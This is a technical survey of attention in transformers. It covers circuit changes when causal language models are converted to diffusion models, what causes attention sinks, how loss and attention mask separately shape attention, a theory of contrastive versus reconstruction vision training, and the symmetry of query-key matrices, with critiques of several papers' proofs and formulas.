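On the indirect-object task, Qwen and Dream share about 320 of their 1,000 edges, and the important computation stays in the later layers. Removing the shared edges reduced accuracy to 28.1%, while removing the same number of other edges left it at 92.4%. On Countdown, they share only about 16 edges, and the depth measure drops by nearly 12 layers. Switching off important components in layers 2 to 8 of the diffusion model reduced accuracy from 91.2% to 35.2%, while switching off random or later components left it at 89.4%.

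Kong and colleagues conclude that conversion preserves the original computation when the preceding text is enough to find the answer, and reorganises it when the answer depends on the whole sequence. The depth measure supports this only partly, because the later-year task can also be solved from preceding text, yet conversion moves its computation four to six layers earlier. Edge overlap supports the conclusion even less, since the Qwen pair shares more edges on infilling than on indirect objects.

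The size of the shift is also uncertain. In the main comparison, Dream filled in the missing phrase in three steps and had a depth of 3.8. When Kong and colleagues repeated the measurement with two and four steps, the depth was about 10.6, only three layers earlier than Qwen's.

The comparison is also limited to prompts that both models in a pair answer correctly, which for Countdown is about a fifth of the puzzles. Dream solves 47.7% of all the Countdown puzzles and Qwen solves 23.6%, so the comparison leaves out many of Dream's successes, including those where a different method might have helped most.

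Kong and colleagues list the 30 most important edges for the indirect-object task in each model. In Qwen, 23 of them start at an attention head, compared with 9 in Dream, where most start at a feed-forward network. The count changes little in the LLaMA pair, from 15 before conversion to 13 after. LLaMA-2 and DiffuLLaMA share 20 of their 30 listed edges, which is hard to reconcile with the reported overlap of at most 0.123 for every cut-off from 50 to 1,000 edges.

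### Less specialised components after conversion

Kong and colleagues also translated each important component's output directly into word scores to see what it contributes. In Qwen and LLaMA-2, a few components strongly favour people's names on the indirect-object task. For example, one head in Qwen's last layer favours "Dan". The median score for how selectively a component favours names is 0.90 in Qwen and 0.89 in LLaMA-2, but 0.31 in Dream and 0.05 in DiffuLLaMA.

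The converted models still represent names. Names make up 13.2% of the ten highest-scoring words for Dream's components, compared with 7.9% for Qwen's. Information about names seems to be spread over more components, with none as dominant as before conversion. DiffuLLaMA still has some heads that clearly favour names.

This method treats an intermediate output as the model's final output, which makes it less reliable in early layers. The specialisation on Countdown may therefore look weaker partly because the computation moved to earlier layers. That explanation does not work for indirect objects, where the computation did not move earlier.

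Kong and colleagues caution that conversion changed the loss, the training data, the way the model receives and fills in text, and the course of optimization at once, so they attribute the differences to conversion as a whole. A useful control would be to continue training the causal model on the same new data with its original loss, which would show how much of the change comes from the data and the additional training.

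### Moving and removing attention sinks

Surplus attention collects on the first token in most causal models and on positions that vary more in diffusion models. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested what causes the first-token sink by training many versions of a small causal model with 10 layers of 8 heads each. They count a head as having a sink if it gives a token more than 30% of its attention on average. The table shows how some changes to the training or architecture affected the share of heads with a sink on the first token.

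| Change | Heads with a first-token sink |
|---|---|
| None | 18.2% |
| Random first token in every training sequence | 27.0% |
| Random first and second tokens | 2.0% |
| Stronger weight decay (0.5 instead of 0.1) | 41.1% |
| No position embeddings | 20.4% |
| An extra learned key with a value of zero | 0% |
| Sigmoid attention, weights not forced to sum to one | 0.4% |
| Sigmoid attention, weights rescaled to sum to one | 30.2% |

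The clearest evidence that sinks depend on the weights having to sum to one comes from the experiment with sigmoid attention, which computes each weight independently. Almost no sinks formed with sigmoid attention, but they returned when Gu and colleagues rescaled the same weights to sum to one. In a model with a billion parameters, sigmoid attention also reduced the sink share from 45.1% to 2.5% and barely affected the loss.

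With the extra learned key, the attention sink moves from the first token to that key, and 73% of heads have a sink there. The key's value is zero, which fits the idea that attending to a sink lets a head add nothing to the output.

The training data can change where a sink forms even when the loss and attention mask stay the same. When the first and second tokens are random, the sink moves to the second token. If every training sequence has the same token in second or third place, the sink moves to that position. Sinks also need enough training to develop. They appeared between 1,000 and 2,000 steps in the standard model, and did not form when Gu and colleagues greatly reduced the training text.

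The experiment closest to a comparison of causal and masked models used prefix language modeling, in which the first few tokens can all attend to one another and the loss covers only the tokens after them. With a prefix of five tokens, a sink still formed on a single token, but it could be any token in the prefix. One plausible reason is that the first token is no longer special. Under a causal mask, it can attend only to itself, so later text never affects its vector, whereas in a prefix it can also attend to the tokens after it. The experiment changed both the attention mask and which tokens the loss covers, so it is unclear which change moved the sink.

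When each token could attend only a limited distance back, the attention sink stayed on the first token of the whole text rather than moving to the first token in each query's window. With very small windows, no sinks formed.

These results suggest that sinks exist because of softmax, and that the data and the attention mask influence where they form. Rulli and colleagues studied the moving sinks of diffusion models only after training, and no one appears to have trained matched causal and diffusion models and compared their sinks.

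### Separating the attention mask from the loss

A complete experiment would train a model for every combination of loss and attention mask. However, ordinary next-token prediction works only with a causal mask, so researchers have to change the task slightly to separate the two factors.

The best-matched large causal and masked models come from *Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Ettin, a collection of paired models with 17 million to 1 billion parameters. The two models in each pair have the same architecture and were trained on the same data, up to 2 trillion tokens. They differ only in the loss and the attention mask, so comparing them does not separate the effects of the two. The release also includes more than 200 training checkpoints and the order of the data, so researchers could track when each type of head appears. There appears to be no published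 study of the heads in these models.

Weller and colleagues also converted trained models in both directions, using 50 billion more tokens of training. A masked model with 400 million parameters did better than a 1-billion-parameter model converted from causal to masked training on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. A converted model is evidently not equivalent to one trained with the new loss and attention mask from the start. Dream and DiffuLLaMA were converted from causal models, so their attention heads may reflect that origin as well as the diffusion loss.

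In *On the Role of Bidirectionality in Language Model Pre-Training*, Artetxe, Du and colleagues (2022) combined a masked loss with causal attention by moving the hidden tokens to the end of the document while keeping their original position embeddings. Each hidden token could then attend to text from both sides, although no token attended to a later one in the rearranged sequence. For next-token prediction, they allowed attention in both directions within a prefix of random length and computed the loss on the rest.

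The table shows average accuracy on six language tasks after fine-tuning, for models with 355 million parameters.

| Training task | Causal attention | Attention in both directions |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next token | 85.8% | 86.2% (prefix only) |
| Predict hidden tokens | 85.2% | 88.0% |

Changing the loss makes little difference with causal attention, but allowing attention in both directions adds 2.8 points when the loss is masked. The benefit thus seems to come from combining the masked loss with bidirectional attention, not from the masked loss alone. The comparison is not perfectly balanced, because the masked models predict only about 15% of the tokens in a document.

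Artetxe and colleagues also changed the attention mask during fine-tuning. The next-token model fell from 85.8% to 77.1% when it could attend in both directions, and the ordinary masked model fell from 88.0% to 81.0% when it could attend only to the left. The masked model with causal attention hardly changed (85.2% to 85.1%). Models trained with a causal mask therefore depend on it to different degrees, and the loss appears to influence how much.

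Artetxe and colleagues did not measure attention heads, but their masked model with causal attention would be a good test of how the masked loss shapes the induction circuit when attention runs in only one direction. In the diffusion models of Catruna and Radoi, both the hidden position and the source token need information about their right neighbours. With the rearranged text, a hidden token could still attend to its right neighbour, but the visible source token could not. The model might therefore learn only the half of the circuit that uses left neighbours. Or an induction head might attend to the source token's right neighbour and copy information about the source token that an earlier head stored there.

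## A mathematical model of attention under contrastive and reconstruction losses

Experiments show that changing the loss changes attention, but not how a given loss produces a given attention map. Huang, Wen, Chi and Liang work this out in *A Theoretical Analysis of Self-Supervised Learning for Vision Transformers*, for a transformer small enough to analyse completely. They prove that a head trained to reconstruct hidden patches learns to attend to a different area for each part of the picture, while a head trained with a contrastive loss learns to attend to the same large area from every part. The contrastive result is much like the collapse across queries that Park and colleagues observed in MoCo v3.

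The paper dates from March 2024 and was revised in February 2025. A workshop version, *How Transformers Learn Diverse Attention Correlations in Masked Vision Pretraining*, covered only reconstruction, and the contrastive part came later.

### Pictures with one large area and many small ones

In the model, a picture has P patches and belongs to one of a few clusters. Each cluster has its own layout, which divides the patches into areas. All patches in area j have the same content,

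Xₚ = zⱼ vⱼ

where vⱼ is the feature of that area, a fixed direction of length one, and zⱼ is a strength that varies from picture to picture. Every area of every cluster has a different feature, and all the features are at right angles to each other.

Each cluster has one global area, with about P^κc patches, and many local areas, with about P^κs patches each. The exponent κc lies between about 0.5 and 1, and κs is at most 0.5. Huang and colleagues give the fur of an animal as an example of a global feature and the texture of background leaves as a local one. The patches in an area don't have to be adjacent, so "global" and "local" refer only to the number of patches, not distance.

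In a picture of 10,000 patches, with κc = 0.9 and κs = 0.3, the global area has about 3,981 patches, or 40% of the picture, and each local area has about 16. With κc = 0.6 and κs = 0.4, the global area has about 251 patches and each local area has about 40. The global area is still the largest, but it covers only 2.5% of the picture.

### One head and two losses

The transformer has one layer with one head and no feed-forward network or skip connection. Its value matrix is fixed at the identity, so the head's output is a weighted average of the patch contents. Only the query-key matrix Q changes during training. It starts at zero, so at first every query attends equally to all patches.

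Each position p also has a fixed embedding eₚ, at right angles to the features and to the other embeddings. For reconstruction, the raw attention score from patch p to patch q is

score(p,q) = (Xₚ + eₚ)ᵀ Q (X_q + e_q)

Random masking sets the content of hidden patches to zero, and the loss is half the squared error on those patches. A hidden patch p therefore has only its position to form a query from. Its score for a visible patch q in area m is

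score(p,q) = z_m · eₚᵀQv_m + eₚᵀQe_q

The first term links a position to a feature, and the second links two positions. Either could in principle make a hidden patch attend to its own area.

The contrastive model uses a simpler score, eₚᵀQX_q, in which the query contains only a position and the key only content. It averages the head's outputs over all queries to get one vector per picture. Two random maskings of the same picture form a positive pair, and other pictures serve as negatives. The loss is InfoNCE plus a penalty on the size of Q. Huang and colleagues add a little noise to the patches to rule out trivial solutions.

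### What the two losses reward

Let Aᵢ be the share of a query's attention that goes to visible patches in area i. For a hidden patch in area j, the head's output is Σᵢ Aᵢzᵢvᵢ, while the correct answer is zⱼvⱼ. Because the features are at right angles, the reconstruction loss for this patch is

½ [ (1 − Aⱼ)² zⱼ² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Aᵢ² zᵢ² ]

The loss is zero only when all the attention goes to visible patches in the hidden patch's own area. Attention to any other area adds the wrong feature, and attention to hidden patches adds nothing. The best attention map therefore depends on the query's position.

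In the contrastive model, averaging over queries removes this dependence. If Āᵢ is the average of Aᵢ over all queries in one view and Āᵢ′ the same average in the other, the similarity of the two views is

Σᵢ zᵢ² Āᵢ Āᵢ′

apart from the noise. This formula contains no information about which query attended to which area. Suppose that all strengths are 1 and no patches are hidden. If every patch attended to its own area, the similarity would be about 0.16 in the example with the large global area and 0.005 in the other. If every patch attended to one and the same area, it would be 1 in both.

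The similarity would also be 1 if every patch attended to the same local area of 16 patches. The contrastive loss is minimal when the model can tell the clusters apart, and any single feature is enough for that because no two clusters share a feature. The loss can therefore be just as low for a smaller area as for the largest one, and the head ends up attending to the largest because of how training begins.

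### The information gap

At the start, attention is spread evenly across the patches, so each area receives attention in proportion to its size. In the contrastive model, the gradient that strengthens attention to an area's feature is roughly proportional to the product of the attention the area receives in the two views, which at the start equals the square of its share of the picture. An area of 251 patches therefore starts with a gradient about 40 times that of an area of 40 patches. This advantage increases as attention to the larger area grows.

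Reconstruction has a more complicated start. For a hidden patch in a local area, training can reduce the error by raising the score for the patch's own feature or by lowering the score for the global feature, which contaminates the output most. The gradient for the first change is proportional to the attention on the patch's own area, about P^−(1−κs). The gradient for the second is proportional to the square of the attention on the global area, about P^−2(1−κc), because that attention determines both how large the error is and how much a change in the score affects it. The ratio of the second gradient to the first is P^Δ, where

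Δ = (1 − κs) − 2(1 − κc)

is the quantity that Huang and colleagues call the information gap. The table gives its value in the two examples, along with the initial gradients, ignoring constant factors.

| | κc = 0.9, κs = 0.3 | κc = 0.6, κs = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Patches in the global area | 3,981 | 251 |
| Patches in each local area | 16 | 40 |
| Information gap Δ | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Reconstruction: lowering the global feature's score, relative to raising that of the patch's own feature | 100 | 0.16 |
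| Contrastive: raising the global feature's score, relative to that of a local feature | At least 630 | At least 40 |

The sign of Δ determines what a head trained with the reconstruction loss learns first, but it does not change the outcome of contrastive training, where the global feature starts with a large advantage in both examples.

### The three theorems

The theorems apply when P is large and Δ is not close to zero. Theorem 4.1 states that gradient descent brings the reconstruction loss of every patch to within any chosen ε of its minimum. When a patch p in area j is hidden, its attention to the visible patches of that area then satisfies

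(1 − Aⱼ)² ≤ O(ε)

so almost all of its attention goes to its own area, whether that area is global or local. Small areas take longer to learn. If the strengths z vary by a factor of at most 1.5, the main term in the bound on the number of steps is proportional to P^(1−κs) log P. P^(1−κs) is about 631 in the first example and 251 in the second, roughly the number of local areas that would fit into the picture.

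Theorem 4.2 describes the order of learning. When Δ is negative, the score that links a position to its own area's feature rises steadily from the start, while all other scores stay near zero. When Δ is positive, the same happens for patches in the global area, but patches in local areas learn in two phases. Their score for the global feature first falls quickly to −log P, up to a constant factor, while their other scores hardly move. The score for their own area's feature grows only afterwards.

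The first example shows why the phases switch. If all strengths are 1, the switch happens when the score for the global feature has fallen to about −(Δ/2) ln P, which is −2.3. The softmax then multiplies the weight of each global patch, relative to the others, by e^−2.3, or about one tenth. Since the gradient depends on the square of the attention to the global area, it shrinks by a factor of about 100, which cancels the initial ratio of 100. Raising the score for the patch's own feature then becomes the faster way to reduce the error.

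Scores that link two positions stay near zero throughout. They would be a poor way to find the right area, because they would also direct attention to hidden patches there, and because two positions in the same area in one cluster may be in different areas in another. The gradient for each of these scores is also smaller than the gradient for a feature's score, which collects the gradients of all visible patches in its area.

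Theorem 4.4 covers the contrastive loss. After a number of steps that grows as a power of P, the loss is within 1/poly(P) of its minimum, where poly(P) stands for some power of P. With high probability, every query p satisfies

1 − A₁ = 1/poly(P)

where A₁ is its attention to visible patches in the global area. This includes queries in local areas. The score for the global feature reaches the order of log P, while those for local features stay close to zero. The same concentration occurs when the picture has no hidden patches.

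The two solutions have very different NMI. After contrastive training, all queries have nearly the same attention map, so NMI is close to zero. If we ignore masking and assume that every patch instead divides its attention evenly over its own area, NMI is about 0.46 in the first example and 0.59 in the second. Attention distance is undefined in the model unless we specify where the areas are.

### Measuring attention diversity in released models

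Huang and colleagues point out that a long attention distance can mean that different queries attend to different distant places. They therefore propose an attention diversity metric, which they calculate for one head at a time:

1. For each query patch, find the n patches that receive the most attention.
2. Put the row and column coordinates of these patches into one vector of 2n numbers.
3. Average the distance between the vectors of all pairs of queries.

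The result is zero if every query has the same top patches in the same order. Huang and colleagues used the top ten patches and measured the 12 heads in the last layer of ViT-Base on 152 images. MAE had the most diverse attention, ahead of MoCo v3, DINO and the label-supervised DeiT.

The ranking agrees with the NMI measurements of MAE, MoCo v3 and DINO, and adds a direct comparison with DeiT. However, the metric ignores all but the top ten patches, even when those ten hold little of the total attention. If the coordinates follow the order of attention, it also counts two queries as different when they have the same top ten patches in a different order. For example, with n = 2, swapping the patches at (1,1) and (5,5) gives a distance of 8, so heads with many nearly equal weights could appear more diverse than they are.

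The measurement is also a weak test of the theory, because these models were already known to differ in this way and the theorems do not cover DINO's loss or label supervision. The averaging argument suggests that other losses on one summary vector could also lead to collapse, but Huang and colleagues prove this only for the contrastive loss.

### What the simplified architecture leaves out

The theory is useful because it removes several differences between released models. Both heads train on randomly masked pictures with the same structure, and neither has a decoder or is larger than the other. The theorems therefore show that collapse can arise without the difference in augmentation that complicates comparisons of MoCo v3 and MAE.

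The two models have different attention formulas, but this matters little to the comparison for reconstruction. The reconstruction loss covers only hidden patches, whose queries contain only positions, so training never changes the part of Q that would respond to a query's content. The position-to-position scores are also near zero, so the reconstructing head ends up using almost the same formula as the contrastive one. Visible patches then also attend to their own areas, so the result should carry over to complete pictures.

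The simpler formula restricts the contrastive model more, because that model's queries come mostly from visible patches. In a real transformer, a patch of grass could attend to other patches of grass because of its own content, but the formula excludes this. The largest area would probably have the same initial advantage under the full formula, but Theorem 4.4 does not prove this.

The mathematical model's fixed value matrix and lack of skip connections also affect its results for reconstruction. Under these assumptions, a head with the same attention map for every query gives every hidden patch the same output, so it cannot reconstruct an image with several areas. The theory therefore cannot explain how the network trained on both losses, which has skip connections, can still reconstruct pixels even though its last layers collapse.

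*In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) analyses attention with trained value and output weights, but on a different task, where the model infers a linear relation from examples in its input. In one trained model, a positive and a negative head work together. This would be impossible in the model of Huang and colleagues, because a head whose value matrix is fixed at the identity cannot reverse the sign of what it passes on.

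The theoretical model also differs from both released models. It processes hidden patches, which makes it more like SimMIM than MAE, whose encoder never processes them. It also averages over patches, while MoCo v3 takes its summary from the CLS token. In MoCo v3's last layer, the outputs of the patch queries do not affect the loss, because nothing uses them afterwards. Their attention maps are a by-product of the query and key matrices they share with the CLS token. The theorem can't directly explain why these maps collapse there, even though collapse is most complete in the last layers.

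### What the data model assumes

The contrastive head learns to attend to the feature that covers the most patches. In photographs, this is often the sky or a wall, yet the late heads of MoCo v3 and DINO mostly attend to the main object, probably because sky appears in many kinds of picture and so does little to distinguish them. The data model has no such shared features, since every area of every cluster has its own. The theory therefore explains why all queries might attend to one place better than it explains which place.

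Pictures with one large object fit the assumptions best. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* similarly considers DINOv2's main objective well suited to such images because the objective matches the whole object with its parts.

The collapse also depends on one feature being enough to identify a cluster. If the data contained equal numbers of dogs on grass, dogs on sand, cats on grass and cats on sand, a model that attended only to the animal could not distinguish dogs on grass from dogs on sand. The model could then lower its contrastive loss by also attending to the background.

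Later work on different data supports this reading. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Learning under Imbalanced Data*, study a single attention head followed by a trained layer of neurons. Each picture contains a random combination of features, and a positive pair shares the whole combination. Contrastive training then retains rare features, but more weakly than common ones. A feature half as frequent as the most common one gets about half the weight. Rare features also have fewer neurons devoted to them alone.

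The imbalance in this work is between features that occur in many pictures and those that occur in few, not between large and small areas of one picture. The results also describe the neurons after the head, not the attention map. Still, they show that a contrastive loss can keep features other than the dominant one.

Huang and colleagues regard learning every area as an advantage of MAE, but some areas may be irrelevant to later tasks. *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares reconstruction with methods that match the representations of two views, as contrastive learning does. It proves that matching representations is preferable when irrelevant features are large, because it places weaker requirements on the augmentations. Both methods still need augmentations that vary the irrelevant features to some extent. The theory of Huang and colleagues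 uses only random masking, which treats all areas alike and so gives a contrastive model no information about which feature to ignore.

### From one head to many

A model with one head cannot explain the loss of diversity across heads that Park and colleagues also found in contrastive models. Adding more heads that start at zero would not help, because they would receive identical gradients and remain identical under either loss. A useful theory would need to start with different heads and show when training increases or removes their differences.

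Some papers now analyse several heads on other tasks. In *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026), Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová find that the heads are unspecialised at first and then align with different signals one after another. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) reports a similar sequence on a task that requires several attention patterns. All heads first learn the most important pattern, and some later move to the others.

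These results may explain why contrastive heads are alike. In the data model of Huang and colleagues, the first pattern is enough to minimise the contrastive loss, so further training would do little to make the heads learn others. Reconstruction would continue to reward attention to the remaining areas. But a single head can learn all of those areas because its attention depends on the query's position, so even reconstruction would not necessarily make heads differ. No published analysis appears to have tested this by training several heads under both losses.

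Head specialisation also depends on the amount of training data, not only on the loss. *Attention Head Specialization* (2026) studies a task in which one feature is constant and another changes sign. Heads can learn the constant feature without specialising, but using the sign-changing feature requires different heads for the two signs. This division appears only above a critical amount of training data.

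Adding heads does not always change the analysis. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026), which studies supervised training with deliberately perturbed images, extends its one-head results to any fixed number of heads. The gradient formulas within each head stay the same, and the larger combined output has a negligible effect on the relevant stage of training, so each head trains as a single head would.

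## A derivation linking causal and bidirectional training to query-key weights

The theory of contrastive and reconstruction losses covers one small vision model. In *The underlying structures of self-attention*, Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025) derive how training changes the query-key matrix in text transformers of any size. They argue that bidirectional training makes this matrix nearly symmetric, while causal training gives it a few unusually large columns. Most released models fit the first claim, but the evidence for the second is weaker. The derivation depends more on which tokens may attend to which than on the loss.

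### How each pair of tokens changes the matrix

The raw attention score of a query token i for a key token j is

score(i,j) = xᵢᵀ W xⱼ

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the tokens' vectors as they enter the layer and W = W_q W_kᵀ is the query-key matrix. To raise this score, gradient descent adds to W a multiple of the outer product xᵢxⱼᵀ. The entry of this product in row m and column k is the m-th component of xᵢ times the k-th component of xⱼ.

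Saponati and colleagues take i to be a predicted token and j a token in its context. Over a whole text, the update is

ΔW ∝ Σᵢ Σⱼ βᵢⱼ xᵢxⱼᵀ

where j runs over the context of i. The number βᵢⱼ measures how much extra attention from i to j would reduce the error in predicting i.

The derivation leaves out the softmax, but this does little harm. With the softmax, βᵢⱼ becomes a(i,j) [βᵢⱼ − Σₘ a(i,m) βᵢₘ], which multiplies the same outer product. A second simplification matters more. Models train W_q and W_k separately, so the actual change in W, for a small learning rate, is proportional to

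Σᵢ Σⱼ βᵢⱼ (W_qW_qᵀ xᵢxⱼᵀ + xᵢxⱼᵀ W_kW_kᵀ)

This reduces to the simpler sum if W_qW_qᵀ and W_kW_kᵀ are multiples of the identity matrix. This condition holds on average at random initialisation, but training does not necessarily preserve it.

### A two-token example

Take a text of two tokens with x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (0, 1). In the derivation, causal training predicts the second token from the first and adds only one ordered product. With a semicolon between the rows, it is

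β₂₁ x₂x₁ᵀ = [0, 0; β₂₁, 0]

Bidirectional training also predicts the first token from the second, so it adds both orders:

β₂₁ x₂x₁ᵀ + β₁₂ x₁x₂ᵀ = [0, β₁₂; β₂₁, 0]

This matrix is symmetric if β₁₂ = β₂₁, but the two numbers can differ. For example, the word before "Francisco" is almost certainly "San", but the word after "San" could also be "Diego" or "Jose".

### The two theorems

The symmetry theorem generalises the example. Let S and N be the symmetric and skew-symmetric parts of xᵢxⱼᵀ, so that Sᵀ = S and Nᵀ = −N. Under bidirectional training, each pair of tokens contributes

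(βᵢⱼ + βⱼᵢ) S + (βᵢⱼ − βⱼᵢ) N

If βᵢⱼ and βⱼᵢ have the same sign and similar size, the second term nearly vanishes and the update is approximately symmetric. Saponati and colleagues assume this similarity without proving it.

The other theorem concerns column dominance under causal training. It states that, above some threshold γ, a column of W is more likely than a row to have a large norm:

Pr(‖column‖ > w) > Pr(‖row‖ > w) for all w > γ

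A token at position k in a text of N tokens serves as context for N − k predictions, and the model predicts it from k − 1 tokens. The theorem assumes that, for most tokens in the vocabulary, N − k is larger than k − 1 on average. Saponati and colleagues argue that a token makes the columns of the query-key weight matrix grow more than the rows when it serves as context, and has the opposite effect when the model predicts it.

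The proof has serious gaps. In any square matrix, the squared norms of the columns add up to the same total as those of the rows, so columns cannot be larger than rows overall, only more unequal. The proof compares columns only with rows whose components vary less than average. One statement near the end is that row norms have a larger variance than column norms. This would favour large rows under the paper's own lemma that a larger variance makes very high values more likely. The lemma is also false in general, because the extra variance can come from low values. Column dominance is therefore better treated as an observation with an informal explanation.

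### Symmetry and directionality scores

To test these ideas on trained models, Saponati and colleagues define two scores. The printed symmetry score of a matrix M is

s = 2 (‖M_s‖² − ‖M_n‖²) / ‖M‖²

where M_s and M_n are its symmetric and skew-symmetric parts and ‖M‖² is the sum of its squared entries. The appendix gives the range as −1 to 1, with 1 for a fully symmetric matrix. These statements conflict. A symmetric matrix has M_n = 0 and ‖M_s‖ = ‖M‖, so the printed formula gives 2.

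The appendix incorrectly bounds Tr(MM) by half of ‖M‖². For the identity matrix, Tr(MM) and ‖M‖² both equal the number of rows, so the bound fails. Without the factor of 2, the formula simplifies to Tr(MM)/‖M‖² and has the stated range of −1 to 1. The factor does not affect rankings, but it changes the share of the squared norm that a given score implies for the symmetric part. A score of 0.51 implies a share of about 76% without the factor, or about 63% if the published values include it. A large random matrix has a share of about 50% and a score near zero.

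In the two-token example, the corrected score of the causal update is 0, and that of the bidirectional update is

2β₁₂β₂₁ / (β₁₂² + β₂₁²)

This is still 0.8 when one coefficient is twice the other, so the symmetry argument tolerates fairly unequal pairs.

The directionality score uses only outliers. Let r be the sum of the norms of all rows that exceed the average row norm by a chosen number of standard deviations, and let c be the same sum for columns. Then

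d = (r − c) / (r + c)

The score is −1 when only columns have outliers and 1 when only rows do. If the outlying rows add up to 6 and the outlying columns to 18, the score is −0.5.

### Scores of released models

The table gives the median over layers for some of the released models.

| Model | Attention | Symmetry | Directionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | Both directions | 0.77 | −0.79 |
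| BERT-base | Both directions | 0.51 | −0.08 |
| BERT-large | Both directions | 0.44 | −0.03 |
| ModernBERT-base | Both directions | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| GPT-2 | Causal | 0.15 | −0.58 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Causal | 0.12 | −0.26 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Causal | 0.00 | −0.65 and 0.01 |
| Mistral-7B | Causal | 0.00 | −0.58 |

BERT and its close relatives score between 0.43 and 0.77 on symmetry, well above every causal model. But ModernBERT, a newer masked model, is hard to distinguish from the causal ones. It scores 0.18, slightly below DistilGPT2, a small version of GPT-2, which scores 0.19.

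Architecture may also explain some of the lowest scores. All the causal models that score 0.03 or less use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys. LLaMA-2's 70-billion-parameter model uses it and scores 0.02, while the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions, which do not, score 0.12 and 0.17.

Directionality separates causal from bidirectional models less well. BERT-tiny has the strongest column dominance of the language models listed, although it is bidirectional. LLaMA-3-8B is listed twice, once with strong column dominance and once with none.

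In models with both an encoder and a decoder, such as T5, a single loss trains both halves, but the encoder attends in both directions and the decoder attends causally to its own tokens. Saponati and colleagues found more symmetry in the encoders than in the decoders, with no significant difference in directionality. The difference in symmetry therefore cannot come from separate losses. The attention mask is a likely cause, although the two halves also do different work.

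### Training from scratch and symmetric initialisation

Saponati and colleagues also trained a 12-layer BERT-style model to predict either masked tokens with bidirectional attention or next tokens with causal attention. They trained both versions on each of three datasets: Wikipedia, the web collection Red Pajama, and Jigsaw, a set of 159,000 online comments. The symmetry and directionality scores both started near zero. On all three datasets, the masked models became more symmetric than the causal ones, and the causal models developed stronger column dominance, though this difference in directionality was smaller on some datasets.

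In the masked models, late layers became more symmetric than early ones and settled sooner. The middle layers of the causal models became strongly skew-symmetric. The derivation does not predict this skew-symmetry, because a single ordered product of unrelated vectors has a symmetry score of zero, and a skew-symmetric matrix has a negative score.

If bidirectional training makes the query-key matrix symmetric, starting with a symmetric one might save time. Saponati and colleagues tested this by copying each layer's random query weights into its key weights before masked training. The table's speed-up is the share of training the symmetric model saved in reaching the ordinary model's final loss. The 24-layer result comes from Saponati's web summary of *The underlying structures of self-attention*.

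| Layers | Dataset | Ordinary loss | Loss with symmetric start | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Jigsaw | 2.782 | 2.758 | 26% |
| 4 | Wikipedia | 0.984 | 0.812 | 73% |
| 4 | Red Pajama | 1.106 | 0.907 | 69% |
| 12 | Jigsaw | 1.419 | 1.430 | 0% |
| 12 | Wikipedia | 0.256 | 0.247 | 20% |
| 12 | Red Pajama | 0.297 | 0.274 | 35% |
| 24 | Red Pajama | 0.209 | 0.189 | 34% |

The models lost some of their symmetry during training but ended with more of it than models initialized in the ordinary way. *Symmetric Dot-Product Attention for Efficient Training of BERT Language Models* (2024) built symmetry into the attention score itself. Its BERT-like models scored 79.36 on GLUE, a set of language tasks, with 6% fewer parameters than models with ordinary attention, which scored 78.74.

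These gains are only indirect evidence for the theory. Copying the query weights makes W symmetric, but it also ensures that no token has a negative score with itself and makes tokens with similar vectors attend to each other from the start. These effects could help training even if symmetry did not matter. Starting causal models the same way would be a useful control, since the theory does not predict that they would benefit. *Query Expansion and Key Specialization in Transformer Attention Geometry* (2026) instead compares independent weights, copied weights, and query and key weights that start with no overlap.

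### Which token issues the query

The derivation treats the predicted token as the query, but a real causal model predicts token i from position i − 1, so the query comes from the previous token. In the two-token example, the model would predict the second token from the first, which can attend only to itself. Its attention weight is 1 whatever W contains, so W would not change. The product x₂x₁ᵀ appears only when the model predicts a third token from the second, with the second attending to the first.

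The asymmetry remains after this correction because the query token still never comes before the key token. But it now results from the causal mask rather than from which token the model is trained to predict.

Masked models also fit the derivation only loosely. A hidden token usually enters the first layer as the same mask vector m, whatever the word. Suppose training hides each word of a pair in turn. Ignoring position embeddings, the first layer receives the update terms m x₂ᵀ and m x₁ᵀ. With equal coefficients, they sum to m(x₁ + x₂)ᵀ, which is generally not symmetric. Saponati and colleagues count pairs in which both tokens are hidden as the symmetric ones, and estimate about one such update for every four others, but the model receives neither word in such a pair.

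Symmetry can still arise in three other ways. Position embeddings remain visible when the word is hidden, so products of two position embeddings occur in both orders. In later layers, the vector at a hidden position contains an estimate of the missing word and can serve in place of that word's vector. This would explain why late layers became more symmetric than early ones in the models trained from scratch. Visible tokens also attend to one another in both orders, which affects the predictions through later layers.

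### Symmetric weights and head types

Symmetric query-key weights do not guarantee symmetric attention, although the plain-language summary of *The underlying structures of self-attention* describes bidirectional models as developing "symmetric attention patterns". The softmax normalizes each query's scores separately, so two tokens with the same score for each other can give each other different amounts of attention. Suppose that in a three-token sequence, A and B have a score of 2 for each other, B and C have a score of 3 for each other, and all other scores are zero. A then gives B 79% of its attention, while B gives A only 26%.

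Biases in the queries and keys can make even the raw scores unequal, as can rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. In a model with these embeddings, such as ModernBERT or LLaMA 3, W alone gives the score only when the query and key are at the same position.

Saponati and colleagues also compute each published score for a whole layer, by adding up the query-key matrices of its heads. This sum can be symmetric even if the individual heads are very asymmetric. For example, let pᵢ be the embedding of position i, and suppose these embeddings are orthogonal and equal in length. A previous-token head can use the matrix Σ pᵢpᵢ₋₁ᵀ, and a next-token head can use its transpose. Each head has a symmetry score of 0, but their sum has a score of 1.

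BERT has both head types and GPT-2 can have only the first, so these heads may account for part of the difference in symmetry between the two models. A head whose scores are symmetric and depend only on displacement must give the left and right neighbours equal attention, so it cannot be a previous-token head or, in a vision model, an offset local head. Symmetry scores for individual heads would show whether BERT's layers contain symmetric heads or mirrored pairs.

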